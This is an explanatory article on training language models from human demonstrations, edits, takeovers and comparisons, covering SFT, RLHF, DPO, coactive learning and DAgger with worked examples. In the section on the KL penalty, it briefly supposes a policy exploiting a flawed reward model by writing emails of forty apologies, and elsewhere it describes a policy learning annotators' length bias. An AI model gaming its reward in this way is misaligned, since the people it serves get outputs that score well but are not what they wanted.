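# Imitation learning from human corrections as an alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback

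## Demonstrations, corrections and comparisons as training signals

Imitation learning and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) are two ways of training a machine on what people do and prefer, for tasks where nobody can write down a formula for success. In imitation learning, a person performs the task and the machine learns to copy them. In RLHF, people repeatedly pick the better of two outputs from the machine, and a second model learns to predict their picks. The machine then learns to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. Researchers first tried both methods on robots and video games. Developers now use them on large language models, which power ChatGPT and other chat assistants.

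A language model needs this kind of training because its developer first trains it to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. The resulting model is fluent but a poor assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B at this stage. Given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model supplies the right name, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, online gambling law and the calendar for 2009. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) calls the problem an objective mismatch. Pretraining fits the statistics of text, while a user wants something done, and often nobody can express the user's goal as a target for optimisation (the paper's example is a funny reply).

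One way to train a model on human judgements is to copy behaviour that people like, without asking why they like it. Another is to try to work out the objective behind those judgements and then optimise for it. Correcting a model's output combines elements of both, because the person supplies behaviour to copy but does so in response to something the model did, as people who give feedback in RLHF do.

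### How a language model acts

A policy is the rule by which a model chooses its next output given everything so far. For a language model, the policy is the model itself. It takes in a text and returns a probability for every token that could come next, and the software draws one. In Chaudhari and colleagues' formal version, the state is the user's prompt plus all the tokens the model has produced, and the action is the next token, drawn from a vocabulary of 32,000 in the case of Meta's LLaMA. The next state is the old one with the new token added to the end. The model's output therefore becomes part of the state it responds to, so if it writes a wrong date, it chooses every later token with that date in the text.

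Turns are a more natural unit for a model that uses tools. The model runs a search or sends a message, text comes back from outside, and all of this becomes the situation for its next turn. Standard RLHF ignores most of this structure. Lambert explains that it treats a whole response as a single action, so the episode ends once the model has answered a prompt from the dataset. Trainers can model a conversation of several turns as a longer episode, but this is less common.

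### One email, three kinds of feedback

Suppose a user asks a model to tell a customer, Mr Dunn, that his boiler part will arrive late, on 14 May. The model drafts: "Mr Dunn, your part will arrive on 4 May. Please note that repeated enquiries slow us down." The date is wrong and the second sentence is rude. An annotator (a person the developer pays to give feedback) could respond in several ways.

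A demonstration is a complete response that an expert produces from scratch. The annotator ignores the model's draft, or never sees it, and writes her own email with an apology, the right date and a phone number. This gives the model one full example of a good email but no information about its own draft. If the model tends to be rude, the demonstration addresses that only indirectly, by making polite sentences more probable in general.

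A correction is an expert's response to something the learner did. Here the annotator changes "4" to "14", deletes the second sentence and writes "I am sorry for the wait." These edits give the learner the right output at the places where it went wrong. For example, the token after "your part will arrive on" should have been "14".

A correction can replace a mistake or show how to recover from it. The edited email shows what the model should have written instead of the wrong date, but not what to do once the wrong date is there, because the edit has removed that situation. Suppose the model had an email tool and had already sent the draft to Mr Dunn. Editing the draft would no longer help him, so the annotator would have to supply a better next action, such as a second message with the right date and an apology, or take over the task and finish it herself. Either would give the learner an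 example of recovery, which neither an error-free demonstration nor an edit contains.

A comparison is a person's statement that one of two responses is better. Suppose the model writes another draft: "Dear Mr Dunn, I am so sorry for the delay. Your part will arrive on 4 May." The annotator rightly prefers it to the rude one, but both drafts have the wrong date, so the comparison provides no information about the date. If the rude draft had the correct date, she would have had to decide whether the wrong date or the rudeness was worse, and the model would have received only her choice. Over thousands of pairs, wrong dates will presumably lose more often than right ones, as long as annotators check them, and a model can learn that pattern.

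Every edit that improves a draft also yields a comparison, since the edited version is better than the original, but nobody can recover the edit from the comparison. This would be a decisive argument for corrections if they took no more effort to collect than comparisons, but they probably take more. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, remark that relative judgements are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. Chaudhari and colleagues add that comparisons are also easier for people than numerical ratings, since the worse response serves as a baseline for the better one. In *Lecture 8* of her Stanford course on reinforcement learning, Brunskill (2026) places pairwise labels between constant teaching and demonstrations alone on a scale of human effort, and asks whether they are the "sweet spot".

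In a hybrid method that takes less human effort, the person only describes the fault and the model repairs it. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), a person comments on the model's output (for example, "wrong date, and the last line is rude"), a language model produces several revisions, a scoring function selects the one that best incorporates the comment, and the trainers fine-tune on the selected text. This only works if the model can act on the comment. On a test task of removing offensive words from a sentence, the 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 succeeded 38.5% of the time, and the version with about 6.7 billion parameters succeeded 8.7% of the time. Those are old models, and current ones would do far better, but the method still depends on the reviser's ability, because a revision based on a misreading of the comment becomes a training target unless the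 scoring step catches it.

### Copying: supervised fine-tuning

Behaviour cloning is supervised training on an expert's demonstrations. People who work on language models call it supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Write x for the prompt, y for the annotator's email, yₜ for its t-th token and π for the learner's policy. The loss on one demonstration, which training tries to make small, is

loss = − Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

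The loss is the sum of the negative logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to each token in the annotator's email. If the model gave "14" a probability of one half, that token adds 0.69 to the loss, and if it gave "14" a probability of one in a hundred, the token adds 4.6. Pretraining uses the same loss on different data. Lambert notes one practical change: trainers leave the prompt's tokens out of the sum so that the model learns to answer users rather than predict what they write.

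The formula weights every token equally, so the "14" on which the whole email depends counts no more than a comma. It also conditions each token's probability on y₁ … yₜ₋₁, which are the annotator's tokens, so the model always continues the annotator's text during training but continues its own text in use.

The same loss works for corrections, with the edited email or the better next action as y. Lambert describes two common ways to handle conversations with several turns. Trainers compute the loss either on the model's last turn only or on all of the model's turns. If a training conversation contains the rude draft, the annotator's complaint and then the repaired email, computing the loss on all of the model's turns also trains it to write the rude draft.

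### Judging: RLHF in three steps

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set out the standard RLHF recipe and described InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. The recipe begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on roughly 13,000 prompts with demonstration responses written by about 40 contractors. In practice, RLHF therefore includes imitation learning, and the open question is what kind of human input should follow this first stage.

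The next step produces a reward model, which learns from comparisons to give each response a score. Ouyang and colleagues asked their labellers to rank between four and nine responses to the same prompt. Each ranking gives between 6 and 36 pairs. The reward model is a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number r(x, y) instead of token probabilities.

To get from "she preferred this one" to a number, one needs an assumption about how scores produce choices. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

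P(A preferred to B) = exp r(A) / (exp r(A) + exp r(B)) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. Equal scores mean a coin toss. If the polite draft scores 2 points more than the rude one, the formula predicts that people will choose it 88% of the time. Only differences count, so one can add 100 to every score and change nothing. The formula also forces preferences to be consistent in a strong sense: if A beats B 88% of the time and B beats C 88% of the time, then A must beat C 98% of the time, whether or not anyone has compared them.

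Training then makes the observed choices as probable as possible. For each comparison the loss is

loss = − log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

The loss is 0.13 when the polite draft scores 2 points higher than the rude one. If the rude draft scores 2 points higher, the loss is 2.13, and the training step pushes the two scores towards the order that the annotator chose.

In the last step the policy itself changes. The trainers give it new prompts (31,000 of them for InstructGPT, with no human labels), it writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more probable. The objective, this time something to make large, is

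E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π, π_ref)

Here E[r(x, y)] is the average score of the policy's responses. The other term is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The reference π_ref is a frozen copy of the model after SFT. To compute the penalty, trainers sample responses from the current policy, divide each response's probability under that policy by its probability under the reference, and average the logarithms of these ratios. A response that has become twenty times as probable contributes about 3 to the average, which the trainers multiply by β, a number they choose.

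The penalty keeps the policy close to the model it started from, because the reward model measures what people like only roughly, and only for responses similar to those they compared. Our annotator and her colleagues preferred emails with an apology, so the reward model gives apologies a high score. It was never trained on an email consisting of forty apologies, so its score for one could be anything. If that score is high, a policy trained without the penalty may well produce such emails. Rafailov and colleagues give this as one reason for the penalty. The other is that it preserves variety, since without the penalty the policy can collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

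The best policy under this objective is the reference policy with each response's probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Rafailov and colleagues take this formula from earlier work. If the reference model writes the polite and rude drafts equally often, and the polite one scores 2 points higher, the best policy writes the polite draft about 55 times as often as the rude one when β is 0.5, but less than 3 times as often when β is 2. A response that the reference model would almost never write stays rare unless its score is extremely high. In theory, then, RLHF mostly redistributes probability among responses the model could already write. A demonstration or an edit can show the learner a sentence it would never have written.

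Direct preference optimisation (DPO) rearranges that formula so that the policy's probabilities, relative to the reference model's, replace the reward in the Bradley-Terry loss. Trainers can then fit the policy to the comparisons by making preferred responses more likely and rejected ones less likely, without a separate reward model or new responses sampled from the policy during training.

### Who produces the situations

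SFT and comparisons differ both in the type of human input and in who produced the data, since SFT trains a model on situations that the expert produced, while comparisons usually concern responses that a model produced. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) introduced dataset aggregation, or DAgger, which separates these two differences. The learner acts, the expert gives the right action for each situation the learner reached, and the trainers add these examples to all the earlier data and retrain. Because DAgger is imitation learning on the learner's own situations, it is the natural formal model for learning from corrections.

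In practice, these categories overlap somewhat. Fine-tuning on edited drafts falls between SFT and DAgger, because an edited email contains both the learner's text and the annotator's. In RLHF, the compared responses can come from earlier models than the current policy. Ouyang and colleagues took most of their comparisons from models with only supervised training, and some from models trained with reinforcement learning. The DPO recipe starts with responses from the reference model, but Rafailov and colleagues expect people to reuse public datasets, where the responses may come from a different model.

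| Method | Who produced the situations in the training data? | Right output or judgement? |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | The expert | Right output |
| DAgger | The learner, usually after a first round by the expert | Right output |
| RLHF (after its SFT step) | The learner: often an earlier version for the comparisons, the current one during reinforcement learning | Judgement |
| DPO | An earlier version of the learner, or another model | Judgement |

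## What each method assumes about the person giving feedback

An annotator who changes "4 May" to "14 May" in an email and leaves the rest alone may think the email is now as good as it can be, or she may have noticed only the date or been in a hurry. The model should learn something different in each case, but the edit looks the same. Every training method therefore relies on an assumption about the person, and if that assumption is false, collecting more feedback of the same kind often doesn't help.

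### Feedback as a noisy choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, put these assumptions into a common form. They wrote about robots, but the form carries over to text. They treat any piece of feedback as a choice from a set of options, and assume that the person tends to pick options that lead to behaviour she values. To use the idea, one has to specify which options she had and what behaviour by the machine each option stands for. The probability that she picks option c is then

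P(c) = exp(λ r(c)) / Σ exp(λ r(c′))

where r(c) is the reward of the behaviour that c stands for, and the sum runs over all her options. The number λ measures her reliability. (Jeon and colleagues write β, which already denotes the strength of the KL penalty here.) At λ = 0 she picks at random, and at very high values she almost always picks the best option. With two options and λ = 1, the formula is the Bradley-Terry model.

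Jeon and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that a person's choices fall short of the best option by some fixed amount on average, then choosing the probabilities that assume as little else as possible. This derivation makes the formula a sensible default, but it isn't evidence that annotators behave this way.

The options a person chooses from depend on the type of feedback. In a comparison, they are the two responses on the screen. In a demonstration, they are all the responses the person could have written, though nobody lists them. When a person switches a robot off, the options were to do that or to do nothing. Switching it off counts as choosing to have the robot stay where it is for the rest of the task, so the robot can infer that the person prefers this to whatever it was about to do.

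Suppose there are three versions of the email. The original draft has the wrong date and the rude sentence, and the annotator gives it a utility (a number for how much she values it) of 0. The half-fixed email has the right date but keeps the rude sentence, and its utility is 1. The good email has the right date and an apology, and its utility is 2. With λ = 1, the formula gives:

| Feedback | What the annotator does |
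|---|---|
| Comparison | Prefers the good email to the half-fixed one with probability 0.73, and to the draft with probability 0.88 |
| Demonstration | Writes the good email with probability 0.67, the half-fixed one with probability 0.24 and the draft with probability 0.09 |

A model that copies her demonstrations perfectly also copies her mistakes, so it writes the draft 9% of the time, and its emails have an average utility of about 1.6. A reward model fitted to enough of her comparisons recovers the utility gaps of 1 between the three emails, and a policy that only maximised this reward would always write the good one, for a utility of 2. The KL penalty makes RLHF less extreme. With a penalty of strength 1, RLHF that starts from the copying model raises the share of good emails from 67% to 87%.

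In this example, her comparisons contain no information that her demonstrations lack. The ratio of 0.67 to 0.24 in her demonstrations reveals the same gap of 1 as her comparisons do. Inferring rewards from demonstrations is called inverse reinforcement learning. The improvement over her own writing comes from assuming that her worse emails are slips, an assumption that copying doesn't make. If she writes the rude sentence on purpose because the firm wants fewer enquiries, a method that treats it as noise removes something she wanted.

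Jeon and colleagues also warn that when the options aren't listed, it is easy to be wrong about which ones the annotator considered. Suppose it never occurs to her to apologise. Her real options are then only the half-fixed email and the draft, and she writes the half-fixed one 73% of the time. A model that copies her rarely learns to write the good email. Inverse reinforcement learning does worse if it assumes that she considered all three, because it then treats the absence of apologies from a thousand demonstrations as strong evidence that she dislikes them. Asking her to compare two responses would avoid the problem if one of them contained an apology.

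Feedback is also informative only about features that vary between the options. In an example from Jeon and colleagues, a robot has to cross a room with a rug. Comparing two paths that both reach the goal shows whether the person minds the robot going over the rug, but not whether she cares about the goal. The correction in their example has the same limit, because every corrected path still ends at the goal. A demonstration is more informative because the person could have shown a path that didn't reach the goal. Similarly, every edit the annotator might make to the draft leaves an email to Mr Dunn about his boiler part, so her edits can't show whether it was right to email him at all.

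### Writing a good answer and recognising one

Demonstrations require people who can produce good responses, while comparisons only require people who can recognise them. Someone may be better at one than the other, and Jeon and colleagues allow for this by giving each type of feedback its own λ. Suppose the annotator writes with λ = 0.5 but judges with λ = 3. She then writes the good email only 51% of the time, but prefers it to the half-fixed one 95% of the time. A model trained to copy her emails would miss most of what she knows about which emails are good. This is the usual argument for RLHF, and it is convincing for tasks like telling a joke, because many people can recognise a good joke but can't write one.

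Comparing two outputs is easier than writing a demonstration only if recognising quality takes less work than producing it. That may not be true for tasks that depend on checking facts. For example, an annotator can't write an email that gives a delivery date without looking up the date. She can compare two drafts without checking it, but if she does check, it can take as much work as it would if she were writing the email herself.

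Bradley-Terry also assumes that the annotator's errors are random and become rarer as the gap in quality grows. Consistent errors don't cancel out over many comparisons the way random ones do. Suppose her preference for long emails adds 1.5 to the apparent utility of any long response. She then prefers a long half-fixed email to a short good one 62% of the time. The reward model learns to score long emails higher, more data reinforces this, and the policy learns to write long emails. Demonstrations can contain the same bias, but a model that copies them produces long emails only about as often as they appear in the demonstrations.

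Since the signals have different weaknesses, developers can combine them. Jeon and colleagues calculated that demonstrations are most informative early on, when little is known about the reward, and that comparisons are most informative later. InstructGPT's training follows the same order. But the calculation assumes that people's choices fit the formula for noisy choice, so it can't show what happens when they don't.

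### Corrections that only have to improve the draft

Supervised fine-tuning on an edited email treats the whole email as worth copying. If the annotator fixed the date but left a rude sentence, training makes the rude sentence more probable. *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* (Shivaswamy and Joachims, 2012) introduced coactive learning for systems such as search engines. This method needs a weaker assumption, that the user returns a result somewhat better than the system's but not necessarily the best possible. One of the paper's examples is a person who corrects some of the errors in a machine translation.

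They measure the quality of this feedback by how much of the available improvement it achieves:

U(edit) − U(draft) ≥ α [U(best) − U(draft)]

Here U is the user's utility and α is a number above 0 and at most 1. When the annotator turns the draft into the half-fixed email, utility rises by 1 out of a possible 2, so α is 0.5. If she had also replaced the rude sentence with an apology, α would be 1. To allow for edits that achieve less than a fraction α of the possible gain, or make the text worse, Shivaswamy and Joachims subtract a slack term ξ from the right-hand side. In a still weaker version, the inequality only has to hold on average over the edits the user might make. *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback* (2016) applies this version to people who improve a robot's planned movements.

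The learning algorithm is simple. It scores each response by a weighted sum of its features and presents the response with the highest score. When the user returns an improved version, it adds that version's features to the weights and subtracts those of its own response. It never needs to know α. After T rounds, the average regret, meaning the utility lost by not presenting the best response each time, is at most

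(1/αT) Σ ξₜ + 2R‖w‖ / (α√T)

where R limits the size of the feature vectors and ‖w‖ is the size of the user's true weights. If α falls from 0.5 to 0.25, the bound doubles. Four times as many rounds halve the second part of the bound, and Shivaswamy and Joachims prove that no algorithm can shrink regret at a faster rate in general. The slack part is the average slack divided by α, so it doesn't shrink if users keep making the same bad edits.

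Shivaswamy and Joachims tested whether real people's behaviour yields improvements. They used records of 16 undergraduates who each used Google to answer ten questions, and built an "improved" ranking by moving every result a student had clicked to the top. Based on five assessors' judgments of relevance, the new ranking was better than the original for about 60% of queries and worse for about 10%. The rest were ties, mostly because the clicks left the ranking unchanged. The pattern held for students who had unknowingly received rankings that the experimenters had made worse. This supports the claim that clicks usually indicate improvements, although repairing a paragraph is much harder than moving a link.

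Tucker, Brantley and colleagues (2024), in *Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback*, extended the idea to language models with an algorithm called CoRLL. The model drafts a response and the user edits it. CoRLL then treats the edited version as preferred to the draft and updates the model with DPO. The rude sentence appears in both the draft and the half-fixed email, so its effects on the DPO loss roughly cancel, and training concentrates on the date.

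An edit differs from an ordinary comparison because the user supplies one of the two responses, which can contain something the model would never write, such as an apology. Tucker and colleagues describe this as the user guiding exploration. Their regret bound has the same form as the earlier one but replaces the term for linear scores with the errors of whatever method learns from the pairs.

The experiments tested CoRLL on film reviews, summaries and an assistant task, with models of 124 million, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. No people took part, and a trained "expert" model supplied the edits. In one condition it offered whichever of its samples improved on the draft the least, and in another it rewrote only the last few tokens. CoRLL learned from both kinds of edit. With the smallest improvements, GPT-4 preferred the resulting summaries to the base model's 67% of the time, compared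 with 56% for a model trained on comparisons between its own outputs. On the assistant task, the figures were 59% and 54%. The two methods didn't receive quite the same information, because the expert model wrote text for one and only judged outputs for the other, but edits and comparisons from people differ in the same way.

As the learner improved, the simulated expert failed more often to improve the learner's drafts. In the runs that kept these failed attempts, the share of edits that made the text worse rose above 35% for summaries and 45% for the assistant task. CoRLL still made progress, but the trend is a problem for the assumption that α is constant, meaning that the user closes the same fraction of the gap however good the draft is. Real users would often leave a good draft alone instead of making it worse.

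Leaving a draft alone is ambiguous too. If an email needs a complete reorganisation and no small edit would improve it, a busy user might accept it as it is, and a developer who reads acceptance as approval would draw the wrong conclusion. Goetschalckx, Fern and Tadepalli (2014), in *Coactive Learning for Locally Optimal Problem Solving*, studied experts who can only make small, local improvements, and measured success by how much effort the system saves them. Besides a balance condition on the direction of edits, *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) makes one stronger assumption than the 2014 paper, which is that the user has some chance of producing the best response from any draft.

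### What a takeover means

DAgger-style methods copy what a person does after she takes over a task from the learner, so they need her actions to be good. In *RLIF*, Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) rely instead on when she takes over, arguing that noticing a mistake is often easier than correcting it well. Their example is a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A car that copies her learns to brake hard at the last moment, when it should learn not to get so close. RLIF therefore gives a reward of −1 to the action just before the takeover and 0 to everything else, and trains the policy by reinforcement learning to avoid takeovers.

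In the formal model, the person has one policy for acting and a separate standard for judging. If her own next action is better than the learner's by that standard, and the gap is more than a threshold δ, she takes over with a high probability, such as 0.95. Otherwise she takes over with probability 0.05. She can be much better at judging than at acting. For example, she might see that a robot is failing at a task she couldn't do herself.

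Suppose the annotator would write the half-fixed email herself, and δ is 0.5. She takes over 95% of the time when the learner is about to send the original draft, and 5% of the time when it is about to send either the half-fixed email or the good one. Her inaction therefore gives the learner no reason to prefer the good email to the half-fixed one, even if she would recognise it as better. Under this model, when she doesn't take over, it only means that the learner's action wasn't much worse than hers.

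The assumption fails when the person takes over for a reason other than a mistake by the learner. She may be nervous, have changed her mind about what she wants, or prefer to finish the job herself, and in each case the learner is penalized for an acceptable action. She may also react late, after several harmless steps have followed the real mistake. In RLIF's experiments, Luo and colleagues found that the policies got worse as the standard for deciding when to intervene became less accurate.

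### Annotators who disagree

The discussion so far has assumed one annotator, but developers employ many, and people disagree about what makes a good response. If 80% of annotators write short emails and 20% write long ones, a model that copies them accurately writes short emails 80% of the time and long ones 20% of the time. Both styles survive, but each user gets one at random unless the prompt gives some clue about which they want.

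A reward model gives each response one score, so it has to combine the annotators' opinions. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the feedback but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity. They prove that if the compared pairs are drawn uniformly at random and there is enough data, the standard method ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others on average.

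As a result, which of two responses the reward model scores higher can depend on which other responses the developer happened to include. Suppose 60% of annotators rank three responses A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A wins 60% of its comparisons with B and 60% with C, an average of 60%. B wins only 40% against A but 100% against C, an average of 70%. The reward model therefore scores B highest, although most annotators prefer A to B. B may well be the better compromise, but without C in the data, the model would have scored A highest.

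Annotators in the majority also have a reason to lie. If they pretend to prefer C to B, B's average falls to 40%, C's rises to 50%, and A wins with 60%. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this weakness of Borda count, long known in voting theory, carries over to RLHF.

Comparisons also don't record how strongly people feel. In a hypothetical case from the same paper, a chatbot advises students on college admissions, and its developer asks them whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose that 80% of the students are well off and lose 1 unit of utility by reading about it, while the other 20% gain 10. Always including the information would raise utility by 1.2 units on average, but 80% of the comparisons would favour leaving it out. A model that copied each student's preferred answer would include it 20% of the time.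 Applying RLHF to that model, with a KL penalty of strength 1, would reduce this to about 6%.

Pooling is sometimes harmless. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the reward model ranks responses by their average utility if the variation due to hidden context is independent and has the same distribution for every response, with mild conditions on its shape. The Pell Grant case doesn't meet this requirement because the variation is much larger for one response than for the other. They also show that no algorithm that outputs a single fixed score per response can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons affected by hidden context, even with unlimited data.

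The paper also tested real human comparisons from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which some annotators had chosen the more helpful response and others the more harmless one. A reward model trained only on the harmlessness data scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 3.7% of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get harmful answers out of a chatbot. The rate was 52.4% for a model trained only on the helpfulness data and 25.1% for one trained on both. The paper's alternative predicts a range of scores for each response. Judging responses by the low end of that range reduced the rate to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%. The paper tested only reward models and didn't train chatbots with them.

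Annotators' pooled preferences can violate Bradley-Terry even if every annotator follows it. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) makes the general point that a type of model can fit each individual but not the population. Suppose half the annotators give three responses utilities of 4, 2 and 0, and the other half give all three the same utility. The pooled annotators prefer the top response to the middle one 69% of the time, and the middle one to the bottom one 69% of the time. Bradley-Terry then implies that they prefer the top to the bottom 83% of the time, but the true figure is 74%.

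In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) write that a single reward model represents a "mythical" user, and that a policy that satisfies this user may serve real users badly. Suppose each person prefers their favourite response to their least favourite about 99% of the time, the largest difference in utility the paper's setting allows. If each person supplies one comparison, then for some populations no method can guarantee more than about 40% of the best achievable average utility. RLHF has a worse guarantee, and when there is a limit on how far the policy may move from the reference model, its worst case gets exponentially worse as people become more decisive. Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a policy that no permitted rival beats in head-to-head votes, comes close to the best possible guarantee. These results are for the least favourable population,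 and ordinary annotators may disagree in much less damaging ways.

Users' edits can disagree too. If one user shortens every email and another lengthens them, comparisons made from their pooled edits will conflict, and a model trained to copy the edited emails will produce a mixture of short and long ones. But people often edit their own documents, so a developer can keep each user's edits separate and train a personal version of the model. Tucker and colleagues propose CoRLL partly for this purpose.

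| Signal and how training uses it | Assumption about the person | Typical violation | Resulting error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration, copied | She can produce good responses | She makes slips, or doesn't think of the best response | The model repeats her slips and rarely finds the better response |
| Comparison, used to fit a reward | She recognises the better response, and her errors are random | She consistently favours something irrelevant, such as length | The reward model scores it highly, and the policy produces more of it |
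| Comparisons pooled across annotators | One score per response fits everyone | Annotators want different things, or feel strongly to different degrees | A minority's strong preference can lose to a majority's mild one |
| Edit, copied | The edited text is a good response | She fixes one error and leaves another | The model learns the error she left |
| Edit, treated as an improvement | The edit closes at least a fraction α of the gap to the best response | The draft is already good, or needs more than small changes | Some edits point the wrong way, and unedited drafts look better than they are |
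| Takeover, treated as a penalty | She takes over when the learner's action is clearly worse than hers | She takes over late, or for reasons unrelated to the learner's action | The learner avoids acceptable actions or misses the real mistake |

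## Why imitation errors compound and how DAgger corrects them

Even if the annotator never makes a mistake and the model copies her almost perfectly, the model can still do badly, because it trained on situations that she reached but acts in situations that its own actions lead to. Researchers call this mismatch covariate shift. For example, if a car learns to steer from images of a person driving in the middle of the lane, none of those images show how to steer back from the edge of the road. A small steering error that moves the car towards the edge therefore makes it more likely to err again and drift further out.

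*An Invitation to Imitation*, a chapter of the draft textbook *Modern Adaptive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example from a video game in which a model trained on a person's driving kept steering the car off the road. The model was accurate on images from the person's driving but inaccurate on those from its own. The problem wasn't that the model was too simple, since a linear one was adequate for the task, or that it had memorised its training data, since it predicted the person's steering almost as well on images held back from training.

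### The worst case for copying

Let a task last T steps, let each step cost between 0 and 1, and let ε be the rate at which the learner disagrees with the expert in situations that the expert reached. Until the learner makes a mistake, it stays in such situations, so its chance of making its first mistake at any particular step is at most about ε. In the worst case it never recovers, and every remaining step costs 1. A first mistake at step 1 then costs T, a first mistake at step 2 costs T − 1, and so on. The expected extra cost is at most

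ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2

The total can be higher if the learner makes most of its mistakes early in the task. Ross and colleagues use a rounder bound that covers this case too:

J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

Here J is a policy's expected total cost over the task. The earlier paper *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010) showed that the bound for plain copying grows with the square of the task's length. If mistakes had no effect on later situations, the extra cost would be only Tε, so doubling the task's length would double it instead of quadrupling it.

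To show that copying can really be this bad, Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen (2006). A learner predicts a sequence one output at a time, and it errs at rate ε when the previous output it sees is correct. In use, it sees its own previous output instead, and its expected number of mistakes is

T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)ᵀ⁺¹)/(4ε) + 1/2

This formula applies, for example, when a learner writes a string of alternating 0s and 1s by looking only at the last symbol. If it slips and writes 0 where a 1 belongs, it keeps alternating out of step, so every later symbol is wrong until a second slip corrects the pattern. With a slip rate of 1%, the 10th symbol is wrong 9% of the time and the 100th is wrong 43% of the time.

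| Steps | Slip rate | Expected mistakes if slips didn't compound | Expected mistakes from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 1 | 28.7 |
| 200 | 1% | 2 | 75.9 |
| 100 | 0.1% | 0.1 | 4.7 |
| 200 | 0.1% | 0.2 | 17.7 |

At the lower slip rate, doubling the length nearly quadruples the mistakes, consistent with the quadratic bound. At the higher rate, mistakes grow more slowly because a learner that is out of step half the time can't get worse.

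Errors compound less than this in most text. A wrong date in the first line of an email doesn't make the grammar of the next paragraph wrong. The textbook chapter recommends treating T as the length over which one mistake can propagate, which may be much shorter than the whole task. That might be a sentence or two in the email, but it could be the entire rest of the task for a model that has deleted a file it needs. Later theory also narrows the gap between copying and interactive methods, under further assumptions.

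### DAgger step by step

The simplest way to collect the expert's advice in the learner's own situations is forward training, which uses a separate policy for each step of the task. The trainers fit a policy for step 1, run it, and ask the expert what she would do at step 2 in the situations that result. They fit a second policy to her answers, then repeat the process for each later step. Each policy therefore faces the kind of situation it trained on. But a task with 1,000 steps needs 1,000 policies, and the trainers can't stop before fitting the last one.

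DAgger gets a similar guarantee with a single policy. Ross and colleagues give the following version of the algorithm, where π* is the expert and π̂ᵢ is the learner in round i.

1. Start with an empty dataset D and any policy π̂₁.
2. In round i, form an acting policy πᵢ = βᵢπ* + (1 − βᵢ)π̂ᵢ. At each step, this policy takes the expert's action with probability βᵢ and the learner's action otherwise.
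3. Let πᵢ perform the task several times, for T steps each, and record every situation s that it reaches.
4. Ask the expert what she would do in each of those situations. This gives a set of pairs (s, π*(s)).
5. Add the pairs to D, keeping everything from earlier rounds.
6. Train the next policy, π̂ᵢ₊₁, to copy the expert on all of D. This is ordinary supervised learning.
7. After N rounds, return whichever policy does best in a validation test.

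The expert's answers in step 4 become training data, but nobody carries them out. In a driving game, the learner keeps steering while the expert indicates how she would steer, so the car goes on drifting towards the edge and she has to show what to do there too. If she took the wheel at the first sign of trouble, the dataset would contain far fewer examples from near the edge.

Ross and colleagues usually set the mixing weight βᵢ (unrelated to the β in RLHF's KL penalty) to 1 in the first round, which makes that round a set of ordinary demonstrations. The simplest choice after that is 0, so the learner always acts alone. Trainers can instead reduce the weight gradually, for example from 1 to 0.5 to 0.25, because an early policy makes many mistakes and reaches situations that a better policy would never see. Advice about those situations is largely wasted. The theory only requires the average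 weight to approach zero as the rounds go on.

Keeping the old data matters because the learner can otherwise forget what it learned in earlier rounds. If the trainers trained it on only the latest round's data, a car that had just learned to steer back from the edge might forget how to drive down the middle, and the next round would have to teach it that again.

### Why training on all past rounds works

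This procedure may not stabilize, because each change to the policy changes the situations it reaches, so the trainers are always fitting it to situations that an earlier policy reached. Ross and colleagues address this by treating DAgger as online learning, in which a learner repeatedly commits to a policy and only then finds out how it will be scored. In round i, the score is the rate at which a policy disagrees with the expert in the situations that round i's policy reached.

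A learner's average regret is its average loss over all rounds minus the average loss of the one fixed policy that would have done best over those rounds. A no-regret learner is one whose average regret shrinks to zero. Follow-the-leader, the strategy of choosing the policy that best fits all the data so far, is no-regret if the loss is strongly convex, which roughly means bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. Duisterhof, Truong and Agrawal (2025) explain in *DAgger & Covariate Shift in IL* that the policy changes less and less because each new round is a shrinking fraction of the dataset. By round 50, for example, the new data make up only 2% of the total. The next policy will therefore reach situations much like those it has just trained on.

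Suppose the best fixed policy disagrees with the expert in 2% of situations over all the rounds, and the learner's average regret is 1%. The learner's average error is then 3%. If the learner acted alone in each round, each policy's error was measured in the situations it reached itself. At least one policy must do no worse than the average, so it errs at most 3% of the time in its own situations. Behaviour cloning doesn't guarantee this, because its error rate applies only to the expert's situations.

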